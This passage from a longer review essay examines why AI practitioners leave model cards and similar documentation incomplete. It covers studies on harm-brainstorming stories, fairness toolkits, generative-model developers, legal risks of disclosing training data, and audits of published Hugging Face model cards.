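| Minutes on the first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in the first section | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New categories added in the second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

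People who read sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as those who read ordinary ones. Reading time can't explain much of the gap, since two stories of either type take only a couple of minutes, although some participants asked for more stories and one spent 31 minutes working through five.

The sticky-story group also added about 4.5 times as many new categories of harm as the ordinary-story group. This ratio exaggerates the effect, because the ordinary-story group had named more categories to begin with and added very few. Across both sections, participants named an average of 2.19 categories with sticky stories, about 42% more than the 1.54 with ordinary ones. The averages imply groups of 16 and 13 people, so a larger study could easily produce different figures.

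Six participants had left the list of harms blank in the first section. Five of them then read sticky stories, and all five listed harms afterwards. The sixth read ordinary stories and listed none. However, one of the five was a champion, so leaving the list blank does not always mean that the writer doesn't care.

One of the two most dismissive participants, who worked on tools that generate code, spent two minutes on the first section, listed nothing, and said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." The participant first found the stories very implausible, but then agreed that such a tool could work worse on code that was not in English, and finally said, "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI." The participant had known about problems of this kind but thought of them as "just tool issues".

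A form that asked "for whom does this work worse?" might have got the same answer without a story. The ordinary stories were also about the participant's own project, so that alone was not enough. In a separate check of 240 stories, an automated judge rated 98% of the ordinary ones relevant and 89% of the sticky ones. The two kinds differed most in how concrete and surprising they were.

The experiment is good evidence that some practitioners wrongly believe the questions do not apply to their model, but weaker evidence that stories would improve documentation at work. A researcher was present throughout, and thinking aloud may have made people more thorough than usual. The experiment measured time and the number and variety of harms, but not whether the harms were likely. A severe story that a language model invented could lead someone to document a danger that will never arise and miss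 a more ordinary one.

In the later version of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2026) expect practitioners to grow numb to dramatic stories, and note that an emphasis on extreme cases could hide harms that build up slowly. They wrote to all 29 participants two months after the sessions and received nine replies. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, but people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

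### Box-ticking by people who like the tool

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) found that many people who value a tool still do not use it carefully, so seeing no value in the work is not the only cause of box-ticking. Fairness toolkits are code libraries that measure how differently a model treats groups of people and offer ways to reduce the gap. A toolkit is not a form, but it produces the kind of figures that go in a model card's quantitative section.

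The 30 participants were unpaid volunteers, and most wanted to learn about the subject or help with research. Twenty had used one of two popular toolkits, and ten had no practical experience with fairness methods. All worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers had planted problems in the data, such as a region column that largely revealed a patient's race. The ten newcomers then took a tutorial on a toolkit and did a second, similar task.

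The toolkits helped newcomers, who had rarely thought about fairness during the first task. After the tutorial, they discussed how their models might treat groups differently and what to do about it. Participants described the toolkits as extremely useful, but 12 of the 30 used them uncritically: six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine with some experience and two of the 11 with the most. These participants ran every available measure without asking what it meant, and accepted the model once certain figures reached a level they had often chosen arbitrarily.

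How people had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. Half of those who had learned mainly from the code looked at every measure without considering what it was for. One newcomer said the interviewer's questions had changed their thinking more than the toolkit had.

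Balayn and colleagues say that a study of this type cannot establish which factor caused the difference. The groups were small, and people who seek out such conversations may be more careful anyway. But people clearly tick boxes for more than one reason. The data scientists at the organisation in the Carnegie Mellon study did the minimum because they saw no reason to do more, whereas these volunteers wanted to do well but did not know how. A bonus might persuade an indifferent data scientist to take a form seriously, but it wouldn't help a newcomer choose among a dozen fairness measures for a hospital.

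Knowing that fairness measures could become a checkbox may not be enough to prevent it. In the supplement to their study, Balayn and colleagues list five participants who warned of this, and one of them is also listed among those who selected every available measure. Selecting every measure can be a sensible way to start, but it leaves open which results should count.

The participants also said their employers made careful work harder. Participants often received no requirements about harm, could not tell who was responsible for it, and left the final decision to whoever had asked for the model. Several worked on harms as volunteers at their own companies. One complained that the organisation had to appreciate the work "for you to spend the time", which concerns both *b* and time.

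### Whether "no value" means "no time"

A practitioner who has not looked for problems may say there are none, because that sounds like a professional judgement and ends the conversation sooner, while admitting to a lack of time sounds like an excuse. The data scientist who reported no concerns may therefore have been busy rather than sceptical. Project teams in that organisation did put client deadlines ahead of responsible AI.

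The story experiment provides a partial test, because its participants had set aside an hour and had no client waiting. Six of them still listed no harms in the first section. The five who then read sticky stories listed some, though they had no extra time, so a shortage of time is a poor explanation for the earlier blanks. Some participants may still have wanted to finish early, and one who read ordinary stories asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" At work, practitioners would also have to fit an extra ten minutes per section around a deadline.

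The behaviour of product teams supports the same view. Ahlawat and colleagues found that teams which usually had no time for ethics work made time during an election or a public scandal, or when a lawyer told them to. They were probably as busy as before, but the work had become a higher priority.

However, the story experiment asked people to imagine harms, which takes thought but little searching. Other fields on the form require facts that people can't get from a story, such as the loan model's error rate for older women. The data scientist who skipped the fairness and validation sections could have thought them pointless, but they are also among the hardest to complete, so effort would explain her choice equally well.

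A manager who is told that a form does not apply could give the team a free afternoon to complete it. If the harms section is still blank afterwards, the team probably did think the question was irrelevant, and the manager should ask why.

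## The view that many questions cannot be answered, or not safely

A developer who builds language models for writing stories left the usual test scores off the model card. The standard tests cover subjects such as mathematics and factual questions, and the developer knew of no good test for storytelling, so spending more time on the card would not have helped.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, argue that such cases are typical of generative models, which produce text, images or speech. Earlier interview studies attributed incomplete documentation mostly to organisational barriers, which implies that the answers exist and somebody could write them down given time and a reason. Tang and colleagues think developers of generative models often don't know what they ought to report, how to measure it, or whose job it is. Developers also sometimes know an answer but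 consider it dangerous to publish.

### Seventeen developers of generative models

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for 30 to 65 minutes each and paid them $60. All lived in the United States or the European Union and had documented a generative model on an open-source platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub, where other people can modify a model and share the result. Fourteen fine-tuned models, training an existing model further for a narrower purpose. Only two built base models, the large general models that others start from.

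The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and social media, and wrote to developers whose models were among the most downloaded on Hugging Face. Six of the 17 interviewees had models with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Nine let the researchers analyse their published documents. The researchers had drawn their themes from the interviews before this analysis, so the documents mostly illustrate the themes and do not test them.

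The interview questions also make it hard to say whether uncertainty matters more than workload. Some asked how developers decide what to disclose when a test has no agreed right answer, so uncertainty was bound to come up. Tang and colleagues do not count how many people raised each problem. However, two of the researchers, Michael Madaio and Amy Winecoff, had worked on earlier studies of organisational obstacles and still thought these obstacles were not the whole explanation.

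### Whether anyone wants the ethics sections

Open-source programmers usually share what they know through short notes and conversation. The storytelling developer said that users skip the model card and ask questions on Discord, a chat service. Another developer found long model cards too slow to read and preferred to learn by trying the model. Such developers doubted that documentation norms from the responsible-AI community applied to them. Tang and colleagues add that open-source programmers have traditionally let people use their code however they like, which is hard to reconcile with a list of inappropriate uses.

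Two developers had worked on thorough ethics sections and got no response to them. One was on an academic team that had documented its model's limitations, including the language families it covered poorly. The other's team had removed training data when its owners objected, and had red-teamed the model, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The second developer thought people would call the section good, but said "they don't find it necessary".

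Both teams had models with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so they had users. Some of those users may have read the ethics section, since someone who reads about a limitation and picks another model has no reason to write in. But the developers heard nothing and concluded that the work was not worth much. Both teams had been able to answer the questions, so this is a case of low *b*.

### What developers think they can measure

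The bank eventually learns whether each applicant defaulted, so it can count the loan model's mistakes. But two people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is insulting, and no later event will settle the disagreement.

Developers dealt with this by reporting on whatever was easy to test. One chose to check an image model with FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, because it was simple to run and there were other people's results to compare against. The same developer did not report on hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, because companies rarely used tests for them. Another would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable", which was reliability. Bias and toxicity seemed "way too hard" to this developer because, like sarcasm, they differ between cultures.

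If many developers choose this way, cards will contain a lot about performance and little about harm. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found this pattern in a comparison of ten cards with published ethics guidelines.

Even benchmark scores, which are easy to report, can mislead readers. A base-model developer complained that some competitors reported their results on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, under only the looser of two scoring rules. Another developer's model card gave scores from general leaderboards to two decimal places, though the developer doubted that they gave a complete picture. Readers may learn little from those scores about how the model would perform in their own product.

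### What a general-purpose model is for

One developer could easily say what an earlier model they had built to detect empathy in text was for, but could not do this for a language model, which people might use to write poems, summarise contracts or help a student cheat. Describing its possible misuse was "a speculative guess", since anybody could download it.

The developer did make some progress by asking other people. Testing by colleagues felt unsystematic, but the company's legal advisers pointed out kinds of misuse that the developer had not considered. Another card in the study ruled out several uses by name, including assessing people for jobs, education or credit, and its writers did not need to predict every possible use to do so. The "intended use" field is therefore more answerable than developers suggested, although any list will miss some uses.

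Other developers said little because they worried that describing appropriate use might lead people to hold them responsible for inappropriate use. The storytelling developer wanted a broad licence that disclaimed all responsibility. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card it wrote.

### Who should report bias

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples adds a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans. A large AI company trained the base model, a small firm fine-tuned it on financial conversations, and the bank put the chatbot on its website.

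| Who | What they can find out | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | What the original training data contained and how the company filtered it | Who will use the model, and for what |
| Fine-tuner | What the added data contained and how the model's behaviour changed | Most of the original training data |
| Bank | Who its customers are, what they ask and what they complain about | Either set of training data |

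If a bank's chatbot gives worse answers to customers who write in imperfect English, the base-model developer, the fine-tuner and the bank each have a plausible reason to leave the problem to somebody else. The developer never planned for banking, the fine-tuner can say the fault was already in the base model, and the bank may assume its suppliers ran the tests.

Tang and colleagues heard this kind of reasoning. One developer accepted that a model might treat genders differently but saw no need to report it, because the dataset was public and its biases were known. The developer also thought somebody else was probably checking. Another wrote in the card that users should test the model again in their own application. This is good advice, since performance depends on the application, but it gives the bank no starting point.

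It would not be enough for only the base-model developer to report on bias. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the original to produce toxic content. They suggest that platforms give each party a specific role: the base-model developer would document the training data, the fine-tuner would report test results, and the deployer would track how people use the system. Each party would then report on what it can see, but the question about training data would go to the companies with the strongest reasons to avoid it.

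### Answers that are dangerous to publish

Some developers in the study were quite certain of their answers. One said part of the training data was copyrighted and distributing it could cause legal trouble. Developers in this position might publish a dataset's size but withhold details that could reveal a violation. Another worried that competitors would use a published dataset to build a rival product, and a third needed a vice-president's approval to release a dataset.

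Marketing also discouraged candour. One developer asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Another, at a start-up selling efficient models, believed tests for bias and hallucination existed, but the company was putting efficiency first.

The legal fear has some basis, since one honest answer in Nvidia's documentation became a central part of the argument in a copyright suit brought by book authors. According to Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *NVIDIA ACCUSED OF COPYRIGHT INFRINGEMENT*, which presents the plaintiffs' side, the model cards for Nvidia's NeMo Megatron language models named The Pile as training data, and The Pile included Books3, which came from a library of pirated books. The plaintiffs argued in their complaint that Nvidia "has admitted" training on The Pile and had therefore copied their books, Courthouse News reported. The judge let most of the case go ahead in May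 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026).

Leaving a field about training data blank would give artists much less evidence for a lawsuit. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 63% of artists were unsure whether anyone had used their work to train AI, and artists who are unsure will find it hard to sue.

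A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that naming a dataset raises the chance of a lawsuit by one percentage point, and that a lawsuit would cost the company $5 million. The expected cost is

0.01 × $5,000,000 = $50,000,

or about 14 times the $3,600 that a 36-hour FactSheet would cost at $100 an hour. Both the probability and the cost are invented, but even a small legal risk can outweigh all the hours spent on a form. The company bears this cost, so its lawyers may overrule a writer who would happily answer. A bonus for the writer would not help.

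Something like this seems to have happened at Meta. In a copyright case brought by the writer Richard Kadrey and others, *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) recounts that Meta named Books3 when it published its first Llama model, then stopped identifying all its sources. The brief quotes testimony that keeping quiet about the data for Llama 2 and Llama 3 was "a decision by our legal department". Meta's opponents wrote the brief and chose the quotations, but the judge also criticised Meta's secrecy. According to the order reproduced in *Told You Once Already* (2025), the judge concluded that Meta had asked to keep parts of some court filings sealed to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use.

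According to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the court later found that Meta's use of the books was fair on balance, because the authors had not shown that AI-written books would dilute their market. So a company with a good defence may still prefer to say nothing, to avoid having to use it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large group of experts, concluded that AI companies were sharing less about their data because the law was uncertain.

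Another objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeal court heard arguments on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28.

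Sokhansanj notes in a commentary on the case that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead of suing. They evidently thought they could do so without revealing too much. But a summary that is safe for the company may be of little use to the reader. Popular AI describes an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model on one of their drawings. A summary might name a source and the dates of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders cannot easily check a summary by questioning the model, because a model can learn from a text without ever repeating it.

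The European Union also requires a public summary of training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Fear of lawsuits could explain the low number, but companies may instead have been waiting for enforcement, which did not begin until August 2026.

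### Questions that companies used to answer

If a company once answered a question and then stopped, the question was probably answerable. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) can be used to look for such cases. It scores what developers reported at the release of 186 models on seven topics, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand the test. The yearly figures below come from the paper's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

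| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38 models) | 2024 (74 models) | 2025, to September (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Reporting on environmental costs fell furthest, although developers had shown they could do it. One of the ten developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. Another said their company played down bias in the current political climate. Reporting on sensitive content held up better, and interviewees said companies were particularly worried that toxic output could damage their reputation.

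The mix of developers changed between 2022 and 2025, which could account for part of the decline. But Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same company and found that Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The trend is not uniform, though, and average scores for bias rose again in the third quarter of 2025.

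Reuel and colleagues accept that some gaps reflect real difficulty, including those on privacy and on the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. This is more convincing for privacy, because it is hard to find out what personal information a model has memorised. A company can usually find out how many people it hired to label data and what it paid them, or ask its contractor. Even so, only 8% of the release reports covered this labour.

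### Whether "cannot" means "too much work"

Tang and colleagues doubt some of what their interviewees told them. They point to research that measures toxicity and bias across cultures. They also write that developers' choices depend more on how feasible a test seems than on how feasible it is. Outside researchers have also published detailed bias tests of many well-known models, often without inside access.

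Toxicity can still be measured when people disagree about what counts as toxic. Suppose a developer shows 1,000 of a model's replies to two groups of readers from different countries. One group finds 40 of them offensive and the other finds 90. The developer can report 4% and 9% on the card and say who the readers were. Tang and colleagues similarly recommend that developers report the range of reasonable judgements instead of forcing a single correct one.

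The storytelling developer also had such an option. They already gave different versions of the model the same prompt to see whether the stories improved. Readers would have learned more from a few sentences about that comparison, with some examples, than from a mathematics score.

Teams with specialist help wrote much fuller sections. The developer who used FairFace said that the company's ethics team had volunteered to help, tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content, and helped write the section on bias and risks, the only part of the card that developers had not written themselves. One detailed card in the study described showing a model photographs of people and asking it to write a CV, a dating profile and an account of a recent arrest for each. The team could then check whether the answers varied with gender or race. In another card, the writers said only that the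 model might "contain stereotypes".

By contrast, a developer in an academic group said that people who build models "don't really know where to start" with such tests. The group had tested its model informally and wanted to know how often it hallucinated, but could publish only a general warning.

The effort explanation partly applies here too, but the scarce resource is expertise. Another 20 hours might not help the academic developer much, while somebody who tests models for a living could fill the section in that time. The comparison is not controlled, because companies that employ ethics staff may also care more about the results and have more money for tests.

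Some uncertainty would remain even with expert help. Nobody can list every future use of a general-purpose model, and a popular test may not measure what a particular user cares about. Secrecy about a base model also limits what people who build on it can report. The detailed card's writers said they knew too little about the base model's training to trace the limitations their model had inherited. When a base-model developer withholds its data for legal reasons, the fine-tuner cannot answer some questions at all.

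An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. Researchers could give some developers a specialist's help and a ready-made set of tests. If those developers then filled in the bias sections, the obstacle was effort or expertise. Researchers could also ask several specialists to assess the same model independently. If the specialists could not agree on a method, the developers' uncertainty would be justified.

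To measure disclosure risk, researchers could ask each developer for two versions of a card, one to publish and one for the researchers only. Facts that appeared only in the private version would be ones the developer could write down but did not want to make public. Large companies would probably refuse to take part, since a court might order them to hand over the private version.

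## The view that filling in the form is worth the effort

Defenders of documentation forms mostly accept that the work takes hours and that some questions are hard. They think much of the benefit to the writer comes from answering the questions, and very little from having the finished document. Someone who has to write down which groups the team tested may realise that nobody checked the results for older women, and can check them before a customer complains. Defenders also think a form helps people who already have a worry, because they can raise it in response to a question everyone has to answer, without seeming difficult.

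The benefit of noticing problems works like insurance. Suppose, using invented figures, that the loan model's card takes 12 hours, as before, and that a fault takes the team 300 hours more to fix after launch than before it. Cards would save as much time as they take if they caught such a fault in one model out of 25, since 25 × 12 = 300. The defenders would then be right, but 24 of the 25 writers would have spent 12 hours on a card that did nothing for them, and would say so if asked. The studies of people filling in forms do not show how often a form catches a serious fault.

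### What people notice while filling in a model card

In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) studied people writing model cards, whereas some other experiments give people a finished document to read. They asked eight people to fill in a card for an imagined system that would score either loan applicants or university applicants. The participants were graduate students in the researchers' computer science department, and seven had built machine-learning systems professionally. Only one already knew about model cards, and none had used one.

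The sessions took place by video and averaged about 80 minutes. Each participant first read a summary of four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and being fair. They then thought aloud while filling in the card and answered questions about it afterwards.

Seven of the eight participants wanted to limit what the system could decide without a person checking, and the eighth was also uneasy about full automation. One participant realised that leaving race out of the data would not remove the problem, because applicants from poorer families may have lower grades because they worked while studying. Another thought that parents' bad financial history might count against a young person applying for a first loan.

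The card's questions probably prompted some of this ethical reflection. Nunes and colleagues identified 142 remarks about ethics, 49 of them made while participants worked on the "ethical considerations" section and 28 while they worked on the section after it. Only 12 came from the interview at the end. The one participant who had said they were not interested in the ethics of machine learning made more spoken remarks about ethics than anyone else. However, nobody did the same task without a card, and a page of ethical principles and an instruction to think aloud might have led people to think about ethics anyway.

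Much less of this thinking reached the cards. Only 31 of the 142 remarks were in writing. People always say more than they write down, but some of the omissions would matter to a reader:

- A participant designing the loan model said, "Then I can be a little unethical and ask for the address." The card warned that the model might link address to income and refuse people as a result, but did not present this as an ethical problem.
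- Another participant said they had removed applicants' age because using it did not seem fair. The finished card still listed age as one of the variables and mentioned no problem with it.
- Participants talked about the people the system would affect, mostly after the interviewer asked who might benefit from the card. The researchers found almost nothing about these people in the cards.

None of the model cards recorded a design choice that the writer considered unethical, even as a warning to others. Yet all eight participants said at the end that they had left out nothing relevant. Nunes and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the card was the wrong place for such remarks, or may not have wanted to commit themselves in writing. They conclude that a model card alone does not seem enough to make developers reason about the ethics of their design choices.

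A defender of the form could argue that if its purpose is to make the writer think, a remark counts even if the writer leaves it off the form. This is fair for the writer's own system, but a colleague who later reused the loan model would not learn that there was anything wrong with using age.

In *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with real systems. They interviewed 11 developers of four Portuguese language models, ten of whom completed the final questionnaire. None of the ten had assessed the ethics of their model before, although four had heard of model cards. The researchers took each team through the model card and Harms Modeling, a Microsoft questionnaire with 94 questions about how a technology can hurt people, and then wrote up the answers themselves.

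Every developer who expressed a view agreed that the model card was useful for identifying risks. But when the researchers listed 24 risks and asked which form dealt with each one best, no developer chose the model card for 17 of them, including toxic language and social stereotypes. Developers chose Harms Modeling far more often than any other form. They could choose only one form per risk, so the model card may have prompted some of the same thoughts. Still, a list of specific harms seems to have worked better than a general request for ethical considerations.

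Eight of the ten developers would choose the model card over Harms Modeling for their next model, even though Harms Modeling was better at raising problems. In their comments, they described the model card as more objective and specific, and the Harms Modeling questionnaire as too long and general. Only three said they would definitely use the model card, while five said maybe and two said no.

It is also unclear how far the sessions changed the developers' minds. Two developers of one model agreed afterwards that it did not have 22 of the 24 risks, though they may have been right. The two developers of another model had discussed the questions together in every session, but they disagreed about ten of the risks when they filled in the questionnaire separately.

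### A formal reason to speak up

Madaio and colleagues found that many practitioners had reasons to keep quiet about problems they noticed, and that they hoped a checklist would make it easier to speak up. The researchers had a stake in the idea, since three of the four worked at Microsoft, the fourth was an intern there, and they were designing a checklist of their own.

The researchers began with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist. They showed interviewees an example checklist from surgery but none from AI. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a fairness checklist with six stages, each with six to 14 items. One item was to "define fairness criteria", which left the choice of criteria to the teams.

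Thirty-eight people then discussed the draft in 27 workshops of 90 minutes each. In the first round, they stuck notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be particularly easy or difficult. The researchers revised the checklist and turned the participants' comments into storyboards, short comic strips in which a team used the checklist well or badly. In the second round, participants criticised the storyboards and drew their own, and the researchers revised the checklist again.

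The 48 participants in the whole study worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Fifteen were product or programme managers, 13 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the rest included designers and software engineers.

Much of the fairness work participants described depended on luck. One engineer said the team had no process for it, but occasionally somebody would spot what looked like a fairness issue and talk to the others. Many said problems came to light because colleagues sat near each other or met in the hallway.

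Raising a problem could also be unpleasant. One participant said that without a checkpoint, you could speak up only by being "this annoying squeaky wheel", and that they were already the squeaky wheel about too many other things. A designer described a panel at which senior employees told junior ones to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which the designer thought was easy for someone senior to say.

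Participants hoped that a checklist would make raising objections a normal part of the job. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security. The designer wanted everybody to have such a button and be able to use it without being labelled a troublemaker.

A junior data scientist at the bank who suspects that the loan model works badly for older women currently has to interrupt a launch meeting to say so. A checklist would put the results for each group on the agenda, and if they were missing, somebody would have to explain why. The inequality *b* > *c* doesn't include the social difficulty of objecting, which a form might reduce even if it takes a long time to complete. But the benefit goes to people who already have a concern. A colleague who has none gets another item to deal with before launch, and may be just as annoyed with the junior data scientist as before.

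The participants also wanted help knowing what to ask, since many were afraid of missing something important. They asked for examples to follow, items that came up when the team was pausing anyway, and freedom to adapt the list to their product. They thought it would be especially difficult to get the views of the people a system affects and to monitor fairness after launch, when teams usually tracked things like revenue and speed.

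Above all, participants wanted support from senior leaders. One recalled a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics, "and that was magic", because somebody in authority had asked for it. Without the power to make a thousand colleagues comply, the same participant could only write a list of questions and hope that managers would get people to use it.

Most participants liked the idea of a checklist, but several expected people to misuse it. One remembered teams completing software-security checklists and then wrongly assuming they were safe. Another warned that any item with a numerical target "becomes easy to game", and a third said that product managers had incentives to look as if they had done the right thing. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical thresholds and wrote items that call for discussion. This removes the targets but makes a false claim harder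 to expose, because an outsider can check a test result more easily than whether a team has really "scrutinized" its plans.

The other worry was speed. One software engineer said, "I get paid to go fast", meaning as fast as possible without doing harm. The engineer thought the company would fail if it spent three years on a product, because its competitors were on a weekly cycle. Madaio and colleagues hope to limit the disruption by placing checklist items at points where teams already stop. However, they also want the checklist to restrain teams a little, and a check that never delays a launch probably catches few problems.

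Checklists in aviation and surgery have a mixed record. Madaio and colleagues report that airline pilots skipped or combined items, and that misuse of checklists led to several crashes in the 1980s. They also report that in surgery, checklists made nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no significant change in the death rate across 101 hospitals (0.71% before and 0.65% after).

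The finding about nurses is the most relevant to AI teams, since it concerns junior people speaking up. The death rates are less relevant, because many items on a surgical checklist have a definite answer, such as whether this is the right patient. Madaio and colleagues prefer a comparison with structural engineering, where checklists make sure the people involved have met and discussed the risks. But they found little research on whether those checklists work.

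### What the organisation gains

A company might want the forms even if its engineers do not. In a review published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, Winecoff and Bogen list benefits to organisations, which they call hypotheses. The table shows six of them and the kind of support provided by the references cited for each.

| Claimed benefit | How it would work | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
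| Onboarding | New staff learn how a system works and what the company expects | Mainly practitioners' accounts, including those in Heger and colleagues and in Chang and Custis |
| Reuse | Teams find existing datasets and models instead of building their own | Practitioners' accounts, in Heger and colleagues |
| Fewer repeated mistakes | Staff record the approaches that failed | Practitioners' accounts, including those in Chang and Custis |
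| Audit | Auditors can check a claim, such as equal accuracy for men and women, against evidence | Partly practitioner studies, partly argument |
| More careful development | People choose better methods when they have to justify them | Argument, mostly by people who proposed forms |
| Earlier repairs | Teams find faults while they can still fix them properly | Argument by people who proposed forms |

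The first three rows of the table, like the point Chang and Custis's interviewees made about tracing errors, are what people reported from experience. Nobody compared how long new employees took with and without a model card. The reports are still believable, because anyone who has taken over a model from a colleague who left can judge whether a few pages of explanation helped.

The argument that documentation helps auditors does not need much data to support it. An auditor who wants to know how a company tested its model last year needs some record of the tests, and a company without one will struggle to prove that it ran them. The record may not have to be a model card, since dated test results might do just as well.

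The claim that documentation helps teams fix problems earlier is central to the defenders' case, because the team filling in the form would benefit, but its support is among the weakest. Winecoff and Bogen cite two proposals for forms to support it and no study of practitioners. They still conclude that empirical evidence "largely supports" the wider benefits of documentation. That conclusion is stronger than their references justify, and they acknowledge that evidence linking documentation to better governance is limited.

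### Whether the benefits survive outside a study

Nobody in these studies had to fill in a form shortly before a launch. The systems in Nunes and colleagues' sessions were imaginary, and the Portuguese language models were already finished. A data scientist with a day left before a launch might answer the question about harms in one line, without considering applicants' parents.

Defenders reply that deadlines are the reason to make the form official, since Madaio and colleagues' participants said that unofficial tasks are dropped first. One participant said that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, which make software hard for disabled people to use, but "now they definitely block shipping", and it took only one person to ask for a review. This is encouraging, but it is one person's account. Accessibility also has published technical standards and, in many countries,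 laws behind it, so someone asking for a delay can cite more than someone with a concern about fairness.

Silva and colleagues report some figures that support this view. In a pilot with three developers from the researchers' own group, who had worked on another model, going through the model card took about two hours of meetings. In the main study, the researchers needed about two hours to write up each hour of conversation. If developers benefit from the conversation rather than the writing, a team in a hurry could keep the conversation and have somebody else write it up. The developers would then spend less time on the form, although the company would still have to pay for the write-up.

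The participants were also unusually willing. Madaio and colleagues' volunteers gave up an hour or more to talk about fairness, and one said that doing the right thing mattered "regardless of whether it makes you look bad". A checklist that suits people like this may not suit their colleagues. Madaio and colleagues point out that surgeons at first refused to use surgical checklists.

Defenders of the forms have a good answer to the objection about reluctance when they argue that forms help people speak up, because a checklist can give one worried person a reason to object even if the rest of the team finds it tedious. The argument that forms help people notice problems depends on reluctant people noticing them too, and the evidence that they do is weaker. It includes the uninterested student in Nunes and colleagues' study and the sceptics in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, who listed harms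 after reading stories about their own systems. In both cases, a researcher was present and the participant had set the time aside.

The most serious gap is that hardly anyone has followed a product to see whether it changed. Madaio and colleagues planned to try their checklist with working teams but had not done so when they published. Silva and colleagues did not report whether any of the four teams altered their model. The pilot developers doubted that anyone would, because they said it was often not feasible to change a finished model without making it perform worse.

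They suggest starting the documentation earlier, which is also the defenders' usual reply. This suits datasheets and checklists better than model cards, which describe an already trained model. But even a model card completed late could lead to changes that don't require retraining. The most common proposal in Nunes and colleagues' study was to have a person check the system's decisions, which a bank with enough staff could adopt the week before launch.

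Winecoff and Bogen describe two workplace studies that looked at decisions, with opposite results. In one, documenting a dataset helped teams discuss what gender labels meant and agree on how to apply them. In the other, practitioners recognised that people's identities are complicated, but the organisation still sorted people into fixed racial categories with no overlap. Business demands largely determined how it documented its data.

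The practitioners in the second study had noticed the problem, so a better form would not have helped them. Filling in a form is most likely to be worth the writer's time when the team can still change the system and the writer has some say in those changes. A data scientist who receives the form a week before launch and has no power to delay the launch has much less to gain, and is probably right to say so.

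## How complete published documents are, and whether anyone uses them

Someone who learns nothing from filling in a form still has some reason to do it well if other people will use the completed document. Audits of published model cards show fairly clearly what writers produce. Researchers know much less about how readers use the cards, partly because there is no public record of who opened a card or how much of it they read.

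### What a 2022 audit found

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, audited the cards on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Their earlier preprint, *What's documented in AI?*, gives the detailed figures. The site then had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. The preprint gives this share as 44.2%, but those counts work out to 42.8%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

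More than half of the models had no card, but most people who downloaded a model chose one with a card. Many of the undocumented models were probably experiments or coursework that their makers never expected anyone else to use, so their missing cards do little harm.

The cards varied a lot in what they covered. The researchers used software to look for keywords that indicate each section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

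| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
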